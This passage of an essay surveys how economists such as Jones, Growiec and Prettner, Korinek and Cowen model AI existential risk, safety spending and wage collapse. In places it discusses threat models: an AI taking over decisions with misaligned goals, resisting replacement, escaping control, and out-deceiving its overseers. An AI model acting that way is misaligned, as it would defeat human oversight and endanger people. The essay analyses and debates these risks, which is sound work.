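The case for spending still holds, but it needs more support than Jones gives it. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those figures can justify spending percentages close to his, but someone who puts the risk at 1% has to believe that safety spending works better than he assumed to justify similar spending.

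That is easier to believe of smaller sums. Jones told the San Francisco Fed audience that society could easily justify spending $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of GDP, on purely selfish grounds. Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900, and it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. His main case implies that the spending would lower the risk by less than half that much. But Jones set the effectiveness of spending in that case by imagining what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and the first $100 billion would presumably go to the most promising work.

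### What society spends now, and who would pay

Jones guessed that all the companies spend perhaps $1 billion a year on AI safety, which would make $100 billion a hundredfold increase. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column syndicated in DT Next, gives a much lower figure. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, analysed grant databases and estimated that global spending on reducing existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024. Grant databases probably miss much of what companies spend on their own staff, which may explain the difference. By either estimate, spending is far below what Jones recommends.

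Jones admitted that he didn't know what $100 billion would buy. He suggested giving safety researchers more computing power and putting more effort into narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which can help medicine without being generally intelligent.

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on Jones's paper, Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) called the paper's core takeaway "incontrovertible" given what experts forecast, but pointed out that Jones does not say who would do the spending. She suggested that each national government might pay on behalf of its own citizens. Since AI safety is a public good, governments would then be tempted to let others pay.

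She also questioned valuing a life at $10 million. According to Gans, who heard her at the conference where Jones presented the paper, she worked backwards from what society spends on protection against asteroids and arrived at about $750,000. At that value, removing a 1% risk is worth $7,500 a person, or about 0.4% of GDP a year for 20 years. For the United States, that is still more than $100 billion a year, if the money could remove the whole risk. Society may also be spending too little on asteroid protection, in which case that spending is a poor guide to what a life is worth.

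### A planner who turns the technology down

Growiec and Prettner let their planner choose not to build the technology, an option that Jones's second paper rules out. They also say more than Jones does about how the catastrophe would happen.

They describe the future as a series of forks. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability $p_2$. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start with probability $p_3$. Even if they are good at first, there is a probability $p_4$ that the system cannot correct them when circumstances change. Putting these together,

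$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2\left[p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\right]$$

With a 50% chance at every fork, this comes to 19%. Growiec and Prettner do not commit themselves to values of their own.

They expect a takeover partly because firms and armies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to rivals that don't. They also think growth can explode only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. So their planner cannot have very fast growth without accepting the risk of misaligned or uncorrectable goals. An economist who believes that people could stay in charge of a rapidly growing economy would reject this dilemma.

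After a takeover, things can go wrong in several ways. The system's goals may give no weight to human welfare, omit something people need, such as oxygen, or include something that kills them, such as a new addictive drug. Side effects of growth may build up until they become lethal. Or the system may stop working and leave people dependent on machinery they can't operate.

For each scenario, Growiec and Prettner compare total discounted well-being with and without the technology. In their main case, the economy grows at 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% otherwise, and a planner discounts the future at 3% a year. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only below about one in 100,000. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner goes ahead only if extinction is at least 379 years away. If the danger keeps growing along with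 consumption, the planner never builds the technology. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction.

One in 100,000 is far below the 2% that Jones's planner accepts with the same curvature. The difference comes mainly from the assumed starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. This figure looks like an annual income in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar. At that level, well-being is already within about 0.002% of its ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing to it. If people instead consume seven times subsistence, which matches Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner accepts an immediate risk of about 8%, or certain extinction after about 85 years. This planner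 would still turn down the risks of 10–25% that Growiec and Prettner attribute to the heads of AI companies, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends on the assumed starting level of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner estimate what to pay for safety using logarithmic utility, which is much less sensitive to this choice. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction completely, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever. The figure is so high because consumption grows at 30% a year, so people who give up seven eighths of it are only about seven years behind those who give up nothing, though their early years would still be miserable. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's $k$, so when they conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research, they are assuming that the research would work.

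### Gans's reply

Gans, whose 2018 paper described a machine that might hold back from seeking power, set out his doubts in a post called *I think we will be OK*. At the NBER conference on transformative AI, he had met quite a few people, mostly from Silicon Valley, who thought there was a good chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The argument he heard was that the machine would fear for its existence and get rid of the people who might threaten it.

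Gans infers from the fact that nobody is slowing AI down that its economic value is too high for anyone to want to. He argues that people would have no reason to threaten a superintelligence they found so valuable unless it stopped being useful, and that without such a threat it would have no reason to kill them. He replied "have you seen those humans?" when people asked whether he would really be happy to be ruled by a machine.

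He rejects the premise that a superintelligence is likely to have a motive for killing people, though he doesn't dispute the value of a life or the arithmetic. Without that premise, Jones's $\delta_0$ would be much smaller. He also thinks the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI drastically, which leaves little to spend a safety budget on. He does worry that malicious people could use AI to do harm well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

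Jones also worries about bad actors. He put them first in his slides for that conference, with the example of someone who uses AI to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Gans's argument about motives does not address this part of the risk.

His argument about superintelligence also fails to address the usual case for catastrophe, in which people die because the machine takes the resources they depend on. People would be protected if they were useful to the machine, not if it were useful to them. Even if an AI attacked in self-defence, the conflict would not require people to turn against AI in general. Companies replace valuable models whenever they have better ones, and a system with its own goals might resist being replaced.

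Jones would also interpret the lack of a slowdown differently. He told the San Francisco Fed audience that the laboratories are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The head of each laboratory reasons that the others will race whatever he does, and that he is more careful than they are, so he races too. Jones thinks they would all agree to slow down if each could be sure the others would too. If so, the speed of development reflects what AI is worth to each company, given what its rivals are doing, and is poor evidence that the benefits to society exceed the risk.

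He suggested taxing AI chips at about ten times their price and spending the revenue on safety research. Buyers already pay so much for chips that a 10% tax would hardly slow them. He answered the objection that China would race ahead by saying that China doesn't want to kill everyone either, and that two governments can negotiate and let outside inspectors check compliance, as they did with nuclear weapons. This responds to Gans's claim that a slowdown won't happen, but it depends on a treaty that nobody has signed.

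### Jones in 2026

In January 2026 Jones was still arguing for more spending. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones found some of the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts doom, interesting, but he does not think catastrophe is almost inevitable. He thinks a 1% chance is enough to justify large and costly action. That is true if the action is effective enough, and the problem with the ten-year period shows how much the conclusion depends on effectiveness.

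He was less sure that treaties could contain AI as they had nuclear weapons. Only a few people could have started a nuclear war, and he asked whether anyone could guarantee that nobody would press the button if all eight billion people had one.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, Jones (2026) called AI probably the most transformative technology of our lifetime, but still considered a "business as usual" scenario for growth possible. In June, on the podcast that McDowell wrote up, he said that people were creating a superintelligence more powerful than themselves and that "maybe it doesn't end well". His examples had become more immediate. He thought AI could already do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer, or would within five years, so people had to worry about attacks on the electric grid and the financial system.

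In the same interview he described new simulations in which growth eventually reaches 30% a year or more, but the acceleration is barely noticeable for about 75 years. Growth rises so gradually because the tasks that machines can't yet do hold everything else back. He also thought that much faster growth within 25 years was possible. If the simulations are right, the risk looks less worth taking than it did in "The A.I. Dilemma", where growth and danger arrived together. People alive now would face the danger within a few years, while most of the wealth would go to their grandchildren. A planner who discounts the future should therefore accept less risk, unless the medical gains come much sooner than the growth. Jones was more cheerful, and thought that if people somehow got through the dangerous period, they would have "a very great and bright future".

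## What led Anton Korinek to organise economists around transformative AI?

Jones came to AI from growth theory and focused on extinction. Anton Korinek, who was writing about very powerful AI before ChatGPT appeared, has mostly asked how people will live once machines can do their work. He has often described how his views developed, so the changes are fairly easy to date.

### From financial crises to neural networks

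As a teenager in Austria, Korinek taught himself to program, and at college he took a course on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. He recalled in TIME's April 2024 profile, *The Economist Breaking Ranks to Warn of Threats From AI*, that he found the subject intriguing but also boring, because the networks could do so little then. He made his career studying financial crises instead.

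In the early 2010s, AI systems began to beat people at tasks such as recognising images, and Korinek started to think that AGI might arrive alarmingly soon. He told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, that the brain is itself a complicated neural network, so if artificial networks could already do impressive things, it was natural to ask whether they would one day do everything else a brain does. The birth of his first child in 2015 led him to research AI, because he thought it would shape her life.

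For years, few other economists worked on transformative AI. Doctoral students told Korinek that they would have liked to work on his questions but needed a mainstream topic to get a job. He had tenure from 2018, but he told TIME that constant scepticism still made him question himself. This is only one man's account, but it suggests that career incentives kept some economists away from the subject.

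### A future without work

By 2022 Korinek had surveyed growth models with Trammell and was working on what would happen to workers. He and Megan Juelfs, a researcher at Virginia, wrote *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, in which ever more intelligent machines replace human labour and drive down wages. A social planner who counts everyone's well-being equally would then phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. The planner would encourage people to keep working only if their work had benefits the workers themselves did not take into account, such as social connections or political stability.

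In August 2022, Korinek did not yet treat transformative AI as urgent. Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, asked him about predictions that AI would match people at any intellectual task in about half a century. He left such forecasts to the experts, but thought it prudent to prepare for the possibility that machines would largely replace human labour by the second half of the century. Three years later he told Sablik that in 2015 he had already expected very powerful AI within a couple of decades. The two statements are compatible, since AI can be very powerful without replacing most workers, but the later recollection sounds bolder than what he said in 2022.

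### An obedient machine can still do harm

In May 2022, a few months before that interview, Korinek had published his most direct contribution to AI safety, *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), with Avital Balwit, then at Oxford. They pointed out that people who ask whether an AI is aligned often don't say whose goals they mean. They distinguished direct alignment, in which the system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

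They gave an example of each kind of failure. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network, and he leaves it running after he learns that it is making politics more polarised. The system does what he wanted but harms other people.

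Economists call such harm an externality, an effect on other people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. A factory that pollutes a river is the textbook case. Better engineering would help Ted but do nothing about Mark, who needs a reason to care about the damage. Korinek and Balwit therefore turned to the usual remedies for externalities, such as taxes, bans, minimum standards and rights to sue. They also proposed assessing an AI system's likely effects, as governments require before a highway is built.

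The same reasoning applies to catastrophe. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a new model whose release has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing every American. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is about $34 billion. The company's owners and staff bear only a tiny part of that loss, so they may gain by releasing a model that society would want them to hold back, even if they understand the danger and wish no one harm.

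Some of the remedies work badly against extinction risk, however. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so governments have to act beforehand. They can ban a system or set a safety standard, but taxing the risk requires an estimate of its probability, and Jones had to make his up. The externality is also only part of the problem, because if a misaligned machine escapes control and kills its operator along with everyone else, its engineers have failed at direct alignment too.

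Korinek and Balwit didn't work through a case like this. Most of their examples are ordinary harms, such as surveillance, manipulation and lost wages. They mention extinction when they ask what the whole world could agree on. Societies disagree about too much to write down a complete set of social goals, but nearly everyone would accept basic safety measures to avoid human extinction. They suggest that nearly everyone would also object to a superhuman AI that took all human work without leaving people enough to live on.

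Korinek gave no particular event or argument as his reason for taking up alignment, but he knew people who worked on it. He and Balwit thank several AI governance researchers in the paper, and his Lawfare contributor page, *Anton Korinek*, lists him as leading work on economics at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He had also co-edited the handbook for which they wrote the paper.

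### The demonstration in September 2022

Using a chatbot made Korinek hurry. He told Sablik that he first saw a modern one demonstrated in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and was "quite blown away". He realised that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had expected, and asked himself how to spend the time left before machines could do better research than he could.

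He settled on two projects, studying how society should prepare and staying at the forefront of using the tools himself. The second led to a paper on language models for economic research, which he wrote in late 2022 and early 2023. He told a Center for AI Policy podcast in late 2024 that the models had at first helped with what he called micro tasks, such as editing text or summarising a short passage. The journal that published the paper required an update every six months, so he had to keep testing new models. He estimated that they had made him 10 to 15% more productive in 2023 and at least 25% a year later.

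In April 2024 Korinek still told TIME that it might take many more decades to replicate what the brain does, though he saw a good chance that it would happen quickly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out that autumn, and he found them very good at the formal mathematics in his own papers. (o1 Pro surprised Jones at about the same time.) In 2025 Korinek told UVA Darden, his business school, that in some sense AI had already reached AGI, except that it could not keep track of enough information at once. By September he thought that the leading companies' public timelines were "not too wrong". He didn't name a single cause for this later change, but it came soon after he used the new models.

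### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In his best-known model, Korinek takes the AI companies' predictions as given and works out what would follow. He told TIME that he had no special insight into the technology and was only taking seriously what people like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei said in public.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. At any given time, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises steadily as computing improves. $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ is the amount of machinery and $L$ is the amount of labour.

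The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. When machines can do only a few tasks, all the machinery is concentrated in those few and people are spread thinly over the rest. Automating one more task then raises both output and wages, because it puts underused machinery to work and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

As $\Phi$ grows, the workers released from one task after another have fewer places to go. Each remaining task gets more labour, so an extra worker adds less. Eventually people are no scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs. This happens when

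$$\frac{K}{\Phi} = \frac{L}{1-\Phi}$$

From then on, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine for the job.

An example with $K = 3$, $L = 1$ and the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations shows how wages can rise and then fall as machines become able to do more tasks. If machines can do nothing, output and wages are both 1. When machines can do half the tasks, output is 3 and the wage peaks at 2.25. When they can do three quarters, output is 4 but the wage is back to 1. Across these cases, workers' share of income falls from 100% to 75% to 25%. In the last case a quarter of the tasks still need a human, so wages can fall sharply well before machines can do everything.

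In the full model people also save and invest, which adds machinery and makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages can rise for ever. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. Two of them use timelines of 20 and 5 years, taken from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in May 2023.

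| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks every year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

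In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a machine able to do any job produces half its own value every year. The size of the collapse in wages also depends on such assumptions. With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, wages settle at a little over a third of their initial level.

Wages could do better or worse under other assumptions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, labour loses its scarcity after about 25 years even in the business-as-usual case. If machines also take over research, they make everything more productive and wages benefit. A society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Slowing automation would also help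 workers, but the loss of output would grow over time.

The economist Noah Smith argued in March 2024 that people would still have well-paid jobs in such a world because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, their lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so it is more efficient to leave the others to people. Korinek replied in TIME that comparative advantage implies gains from trade but doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. His model supports his point, since everyone in it who wants work can find it, but the wage depends on the machines. Smith acknowledged that governments might have to tax AI or limit its energy use to protect people's incomes, and he was more confident than Korinek that they would.

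Korinek and Suh model wages and leave out catastrophe. They cite Jones on existential risk, but they treat machines as capital without goals. Nobody in the model becomes poor, because a single representative household owns all the machines and does all the work, so it grows richer even as its wages fall. Real people would suffer to the extent that they own no machines, which depends on politics and property. A wage collapse could be terrible for most of humanity without being an existential risk, because people could still vote to share the output. If they lost that power, the collapse would come much closer to being an existential risk.

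### Bringing other economists in

Korinek told TIME that research on the economics of AGI was fringe until ChatGPT and had grown exponentially since. In August 2025 he launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. The following month he took part in the NBER conference on transformative AI, where Jones presented his spending paper. He also wrote a research agenda for the field with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto.

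Korinek advised other economists to ask what transformative AI would do to whatever they already studied, such as labour or market structure. This made the subject easy to join, because nobody had to become an expert on AI first. He thought the NBER had helped by making the subject respectable. He also said that economists had spent 200 years explaining that machines don't reduce the total amount of work, and found it hard to change course when the facts might have changed.

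Korinek followed the same advice in a paper on public finance with Lee Lockwood, prepared for an NBER meeting in September 2025. He told Sablik that about two thirds of income, and probably more than two thirds of tax revenue, comes from labour. If wages collapse, governments will need another source of revenue. He and Lockwood suggest taxing consumption more at first. If human consumption then becomes a small part of the economy, governments may have to tax the capital behind the AI systems. Korinek gave no new reason for taking up taxation, and he and Juelfs had already written in 2022 that governments would have to rely less on taxing labour.

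Korinek also had a free online course on the economics of AI by 2022, and Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, reported a new one on recent advances. In September 2025 Korinek was teaching doctoral students to use AI and preparing a course for his children's primary school. He and his wife doubted that their children could finish college at 22 and then find a job, as their own generation had.

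When Sablik asked whether he was concerned about catastrophic outcomes, Korinek said he would not rule them out and that society should certainly spend money to prevent them. He considered Jones's figure of more than 1% of GDP a good reason to spend more on both technical safety research and governance. But he preferred to work on scenarios where economic analysis could help. He said he would probably have little influence on some very bad existential scenarios, and he hoped somebody was thinking about them.

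Korinek accepts that the risk is real but leaves it mostly to others. That is a sensible use of one economist's time, but it may underrate what economists can contribute. The argument he made with Balwit is about why a company might take a risk that society would refuse, and economists know at least as much about that as computer scientists do.

### Working for an AI company

Korinek joined Anthropic's economic advisory council in 2025 as one of ten members. According to Hendrick, he took no pay, to keep his independence. In March 2026 he took leave from Virginia to work at the company, which announced that he would lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. In July, while there, he helped organise a public statement urging governments to prepare, and ČT24's *Experti vyzývají k opatřením kvůli ekonomickým dopadům AI* quotes him as warning that AI may leave society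 only a few years to adapt.

Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that by July 2026 Jones had followed him to Anthropic, also on leave, and Alexander Imas of Chicago had gone to Google. The companies can offer data and computing power that no university has, along with better pay and possibly shares.

Critics worry about what such economists will be free to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, compared them to climate researchers working for Exxon. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish, but he declined to name the companies. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks researchers who have not been hired are affected too, since many imagine they might one day work for Anthropic and may choose their topics accordingly.

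Molly Kinder, who used to study AI and work at the Brookings Institution, had mixed feelings about the new recruits. She expected them to push the companies to release more data, and said Anthropic had already shared a good deal. But few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and she thought it would be a loss if those experts could no longer speak freely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company's research gives the world better data even when the findings are bad for AI. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, argues that publishing quickly helps governments while they can still act.

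Korinek's salary from Anthropic cannot explain his views on wages, because he published them years before the company hired him. But Anthropic may have chosen him partly because of the views he already held. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, says that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which every worker is automated and look less closely at other harms, such as worse jobs. Korinek has studied that future all along, so a company interested in it could hire him without asking him to change his views. He had also taken his technological assumptions from the heads of AI companies, one of whom is now his employer. A harder test of their independence would be whether he and Jones can keep recommending policies that would cost Anthropic money, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones proposed in 2025.

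The company's main economic publication since then is a model that lets people try out their own assumptions. NPR covered it in September in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), quoting Korinek, the head of transformative AI economic studies, as saying that AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it. Like his model with Suh, the new model treats jobs as bundles of tasks. In its extreme scenario, the American economy grows by 15% a year, nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of those find new ones. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, that scenario assumes AI systems that can repeatedly improve themselves. The usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from the same assumption, but the model covers only the effects on output, jobs, wages and the distribution of income.

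## Why does Tyler Cowen expect powerful AI but reject the case for doom?

Korinek won't rule out catastrophe, but he works on other topics. Tyler Cowen has debated it publicly since 2023, mostly arguing that nobody knows enough to predict it.

Cowen was sceptical of the case for doom in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. In a talk at the University of St Andrews that month, quoted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he described the fear that AGI "may pulp us into paperclips" and wondered how it had become part of effective altruism, a movement that also raises money to fight malaria. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. His view of what AI can do has changed much more than his view of this risk.

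### "We should take the plunge"

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, Cowen argued for his position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a loosely written essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

Cowen's argument starts from the claim that Americans alive today have lived in a bubble. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and they saw no radical technological change. Cowen thought AI was about to bring such change, and that the war in Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan might end American dominance and safety.

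He then argued that nobody is good at predicting the long-run effects of radical technologies. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this. Nor did anyone foresee the long-run effects of fire or fossil fuels. Cowen concluded that the right attitude to AGI is "radical agnosticism", which means considering every specific scenario unlikely, including the one where everyone dies.

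Cowen argued that clever people reason their way into pessimism because destruction is easier than creation and also easier to describe. Hardly anyone can describe how millions of people would adapt to a new technology, so the longer people argue about the distant future, the gloomier they get. He credited his caution about such arguments to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little any one person can know about a whole society.

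Cowen didn't think radical uncertainty was a good reason to stop developing AI. He raised the objection himself, asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that staying on the ground isn't possible. In his view, the quiet period is ending anyway, so people will face upheaval with or without the benefits of AI. He thought AI might also help against other existential risks and prolong American leadership. If the United States waited, he argued, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of a treaty when governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization.

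Cowen did support alignment research, as he would support safety research on any technology, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He looked for a better version of the argument and rejected three candidates.

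Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions have a good safety record, since none of the hundred or so major ones has killed humanity. Alexander answered that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species replaced an earlier one among our ancestors. This happened about a dozen times, and the earlier species died out every time. The historical evidence doesn't establish which comparison to use.

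Another possible argument against doom is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander responded by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could list dozens of things its crew might want, from uranium to religious converts, and killing everyone would be only one of them, but adding more possibilities wouldn't make the ship less dangerous.

In the last version of the argument that Alexander considered, a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. He compared this to doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who were reassured by the lack of evidence that the virus spread between people. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any probability.

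Alexander is right about the weakest part of the essay. Many different scenarios can end in extinction, so their combined probability can still be significant even if each one is unlikely. Cowen also contradicted himself by writing that nobody can foresee the long-term results of AI while expecting the good to considerably outweigh the bad.

But Alexander was less fair to the rest of Cowen's argument, which compares going ahead with AI to holding back. "It'll be fine" is a poor summary of it. Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to give a statement a probability of 50%. Applying it separately to the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will leave people alive but powerless, and that it will leave them in charge gives probabilities that add up to 150%. The answer depends on how one divides up the future, which was Alexander's complaint about counting scenarios.

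Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes a blog on AI, went through the essay almost line by line. He shared Cowen's enthusiasm for nearly every other technology and was happy with GPT-4 itself, but he objected that some predictions don't require detail. Someone who saw the first fires could not have foreseen steel but might have guessed that people would use fire to dominate other animals. Mowshowitz thought that Earth suits humans because humans have arranged it, and that something smarter and faster than people, easy to copy, and pursuing its own goals would end up in control one way or another.

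One answer to Cowen's agnosticism is that a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. The logic is sound, but the dispute is still open, so it would be too strong to call this the best answer.

Mowshowitz's argument is weaker where he says that most possible minds would value nothing that people value. Developers train AI systems and customers choose among them, so the results aren't a random sample of possible minds. The dispute is over whether training and customer choice are enough to produce AI that shares human values.

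Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's plane analogy that he would work on the plane's safety before boarding. He also tested the argument about China with made-up numbers. If the chance that everyone dies is 50% when America builds AGI quickly and 75% when China builds it instead, racing is the better choice, though still a terrible one. Rivalry could therefore justify going ahead at almost any level of risk, so it can't be evidence that the risk is low.

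Aschenbrenner, whose growth model had put humanity in a "time of perils", replied on 6 April with *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023). Its abstract calls AGI the most powerful weapon ever and rejects both "lockdown forever" and "let 'er rip". Cowen's essay doesn't rule out a position between those two. Its claim that the old stability can't last is a good argument against a permanent ban, but not against a delay of a year or two, the kind of pause Houlden later tried to value.

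### "There isn't a single model done"

That spring Cowen began asking people worried about AI doom for a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that evolution would favour AIs over people and who put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen complained that the paper relied on verbal argument and odd anecdotes, including one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them. He asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many.

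Cowen also asked for the leading refereed paper that used "a formal model or calibration of some sort" to show that the risk was fairly high. *Where's the foom?*, a forum post that quotes his request, lists the three papers people offered. One, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, splits the case into a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities. The other two, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, are mainly about technical problems. None of the three is what Cowen asked for. Carlsmith's comes closest, but its probabilities are his own judgements.

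In May 2023 Cowen repeated the complaint on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's podcast. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* transcribes the main passage, in which he said that Covid and climate change have models anyone can inspect and test against data, but that after 20 years of serious talk about AGI "there isn't a single model done". Somebody opened a prediction market on whether he would acknowledge one by 15 October. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen also thought the worriers were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

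Taken literally, his claim was wrong, because Gans's 2018 model of the paperclip machine formally describes how the world might end, although it doesn't estimate the odds of disaster.

Cowen's critics named other models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when there would be enough computing power to train transformative AI, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI would speed up its own development. David Roodman and Hanson had modelled explosive growth. All this work is formal, and some of it uses a lot of data, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that none of it goes as far as modelling deaths from AI. It is a better challenge to Cowen's modest expectations for growth than to his view of doom.

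One commenter on the challenge said that any mathematical model at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge". The phrase echoes Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked in March to warn against arguing about futures nobody can foresee. By May he was asking for equations that described them. This contradicts his warning unless the demand was only a test for people who claim to know, such as Hendrycks with his 80% estimate. In that case, failing it would discredit confident predictions of doom but would not support going ahead with AI, for which Cowen had no model either.

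### What kind of model he wanted

In his reply to Hendrycks, Cowen argued that any model should account for people keeping and recommending the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. AIs would therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while, and Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

Cowen also drew on principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to serve its interests without watching everything the agent does. If the agent doesn't mind risk, it can pay the principal a fixed fee and keep whatever else the work earns. It then gains the full value of any extra effort and has no reason to slack. An agent that dislikes risk will want some protection from bad luck, and that protection weakens its incentive to work. Cowen thought an AI that disliked risk would shirk somewhat but still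 be useful, and that people would stop investing in it if it shirked altogether.

Cowen wanted to see both assumptions in a model where many people choose for themselves which AIs to use. That request is reasonable, and Hendrycks said little about it in his paper. But both mechanisms work only while people can tell whether an AI is serving them and can withhold what it wants if it isn't. Cowen himself limited them to the early stages, while the case for catastrophe is about later ones.

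A commenter on the EconTalk challenge built a small model of that later stage. In the model, alignment rises at first, then falls rapidly once the AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems fair, and it suggests that equations would never have satisfied him without evidence for the numbers in them.

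Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" has the form Cowen asked for, a calibrated model in a refereed journal. But Jones takes the probability of extinction as given, whereas Cowen wanted someone to show that it is high. Growiec and Prettner's formula for p(doom) is closer to what he wanted, but they don't provide estimates. Cowen can therefore still say economists haven't met his demand, though they have shown that even a small probability would matter.

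### Accepting AGI

Cowen's view of AI's capabilities has changed a great deal. By March 2023 he was calling AI a "transformational technological advance", and Sana's interview with him, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, covers how he changed the direction of his career after GPT-4. In April 2025 he judged that o3, a new reasoning model from OpenAI, was already AGI. That was generous by the usual definition of AGI, and Korinek made a similar but more guarded claim that year.

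A month later, Cowen and Avital Balwit, who had written with Korinek about alignment, published the essay *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (2025). They predict an age of flourishing along with a crisis over what it means to be a person. In February 2026, Cowen wrote a Free Press column, "An AI Breakthrough That Will Go Down in History", about AIs that build their own code. He accepted this step in the usual argument for catastrophe but still rejected the case for doom. In July he signed a statement that, according to a Cato Institute podcast, said AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

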